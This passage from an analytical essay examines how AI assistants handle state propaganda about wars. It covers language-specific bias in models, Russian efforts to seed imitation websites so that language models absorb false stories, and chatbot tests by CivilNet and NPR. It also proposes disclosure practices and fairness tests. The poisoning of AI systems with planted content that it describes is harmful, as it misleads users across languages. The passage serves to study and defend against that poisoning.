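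A model's national origin is also a poor guide. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared small open models adapted for particular languages. They asked each model, in Russian, what probability it gave to the factual side of ten disputes about Ukraine. Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian users, averaged 50.5 percent, while Saiga, adapted for Russian users, averaged 78 percent. On whether Ukraine's government is a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the factual side 30 percent and Saiga gave it 95. Kamińska and Klynina think Saiga may have learned from Russian-language writing that refutes these claims, but they could not confirm what was in the training text. Ten disputes are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that a Ukrainian ministry shouldn't choose a model just because it was adapted for Ukrainian users.

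### Planted stories

Some governments are trying to get false stories into AI assistants' answers. Leaked documents about Russia's Social Design Agency describe a plan to create tens of thousands of imitation websites, partly so that language models would pick up the material. A separate network, called Pravda, publishes more than 3 million articles a year. These figures show the scale of the effort but not whether it works, and people who sell propaganda have a reason to overstate its results.

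In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock stars criticizing Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, later asked four chatbots whether internationally known artists had criticized him, and reported the results in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026). It asked the question twice in each of three languages, and 11 of the 24 answers were yes.

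The chatbots failed almost half the time on one false story, but on the six others in the test, only one of 144 answers to neutral questions repeated the falsehood.

It isn't clear that the fake videos caused that failure. Some of the chatbots named artists who weren't in the videos, such as the singer Serj Tankian, but CivilNet found no criticism of Prime Minister Pashinyan by Tankian. A model may have inferred that some famous Armenian must have criticized Pashinyan, and then supplied a likely name. The question was also very broad, and it is hard to prove that no well-known artist has ever complained about him.

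The evidence from NPR is more reassuring. In its test of 15 stories from Russia, China and Iran, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so a user who switched to search would have seen about as much propaganda. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed to refute a story. The sites may have caused these failures, or there may have been little reliable coverage of those stories.

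NPR asked its questions only in English, which has plenty of other reporting to compete with a planted article. CivilNet's questions in Armenian are closer to the harder case, where less reporting competes. Citations also show only what an assistant found in its search, not whether its training text had already biased it in favor of a government.

### What a developer could publish

A developer could publish a list of the sites its assistant cites most often about a war, separately for each language, and mark those that governments control. NPR did this for a small number of answers by matching links against databases of state media, and a company could do it for millions. Russian speakers could then see whether their answers draw on different sources from those English speakers get. The list would also show propagandists which sites to imitate, so the company might group the smaller sites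 together.

Corrections need a public record too. After NPR's test, Google said some of the faulty responses had already changed, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes answers that users flag. Those fixes help people who ask later, but people who had already read a false answer would not know it had changed. A developer could publish each serious error, with the dates it appeared and the number of people who received it, and put a notice in those users' conversations. The casualty figures of July 1940 suggest that such a record might shock people at first, particularly if the company had told them mistakes were rare.

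The company could also report how many requests each government made about the assistant's answers, what they concerned, and whether it complied. The report should include changes the company made on its own. Waight and colleagues note that xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software steered it toward a particular political topic. If a law forbids the company to describe a request, it can at least tell users in that country that the law limits what the assistant may discuss.

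Nobody has shown that publishing all this would increase trust. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, six of the 22 participants trusted the tool more when they could see its reasoning, but showing a tool's reasoning is different from disclosing government requests. The better argument for disclosure is that outsiders could use it to catch mistakes, whether or not it increased users' trust.

### Testing for equal treatment

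Counting how often an assistant rejects each side's claims can't show whether it is fair, because one side may be lying more. Suppose two governments at war each make 100 claims, and 80 of the first government's are true but only 40 of the second's. An assistant that judged every claim correctly would reject 20 from the first and 60 from the second, and the second government would surely complain.

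A better test compares how often the assistant makes mistakes about each side's claims. If it wrongly rejects 8 of the first government's 80 true claims and 12 of the second's 40, it is treating them unequally, with error rates of 10 and 30 percent. The testers should also compare how often it accepts each side's false claims, since it could be too ready to believe one side. To reliably detect a difference as small as 10 versus 15 percent in wrongly rejected claims, they would need about 700 true claims from each side.

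They could also write an invented report in which one country's navy says it has sunk a frigate and the other's denies it, and then swap the countries' names. If the assistant writes that one country's navy "reported" the sinking but, after the swap, that the other's "claimed" it, the wording changed because of the name, since the evidence is identical. Sometimes that is justified, because one navy may have a record of inventing victories. The assistant should then mention that record so that the user can judge whether it matters.

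Testers should ask every question in both sides' languages and in several others, because an assistant might treat the two governments alike in English and still tell Russian speakers and Ukrainian speakers different things about the same event. The testers should come from outside both countries and publish all the questions and answers. Both governments will probably dispute the results, and each should be able to point to the answers it thinks are wrong.
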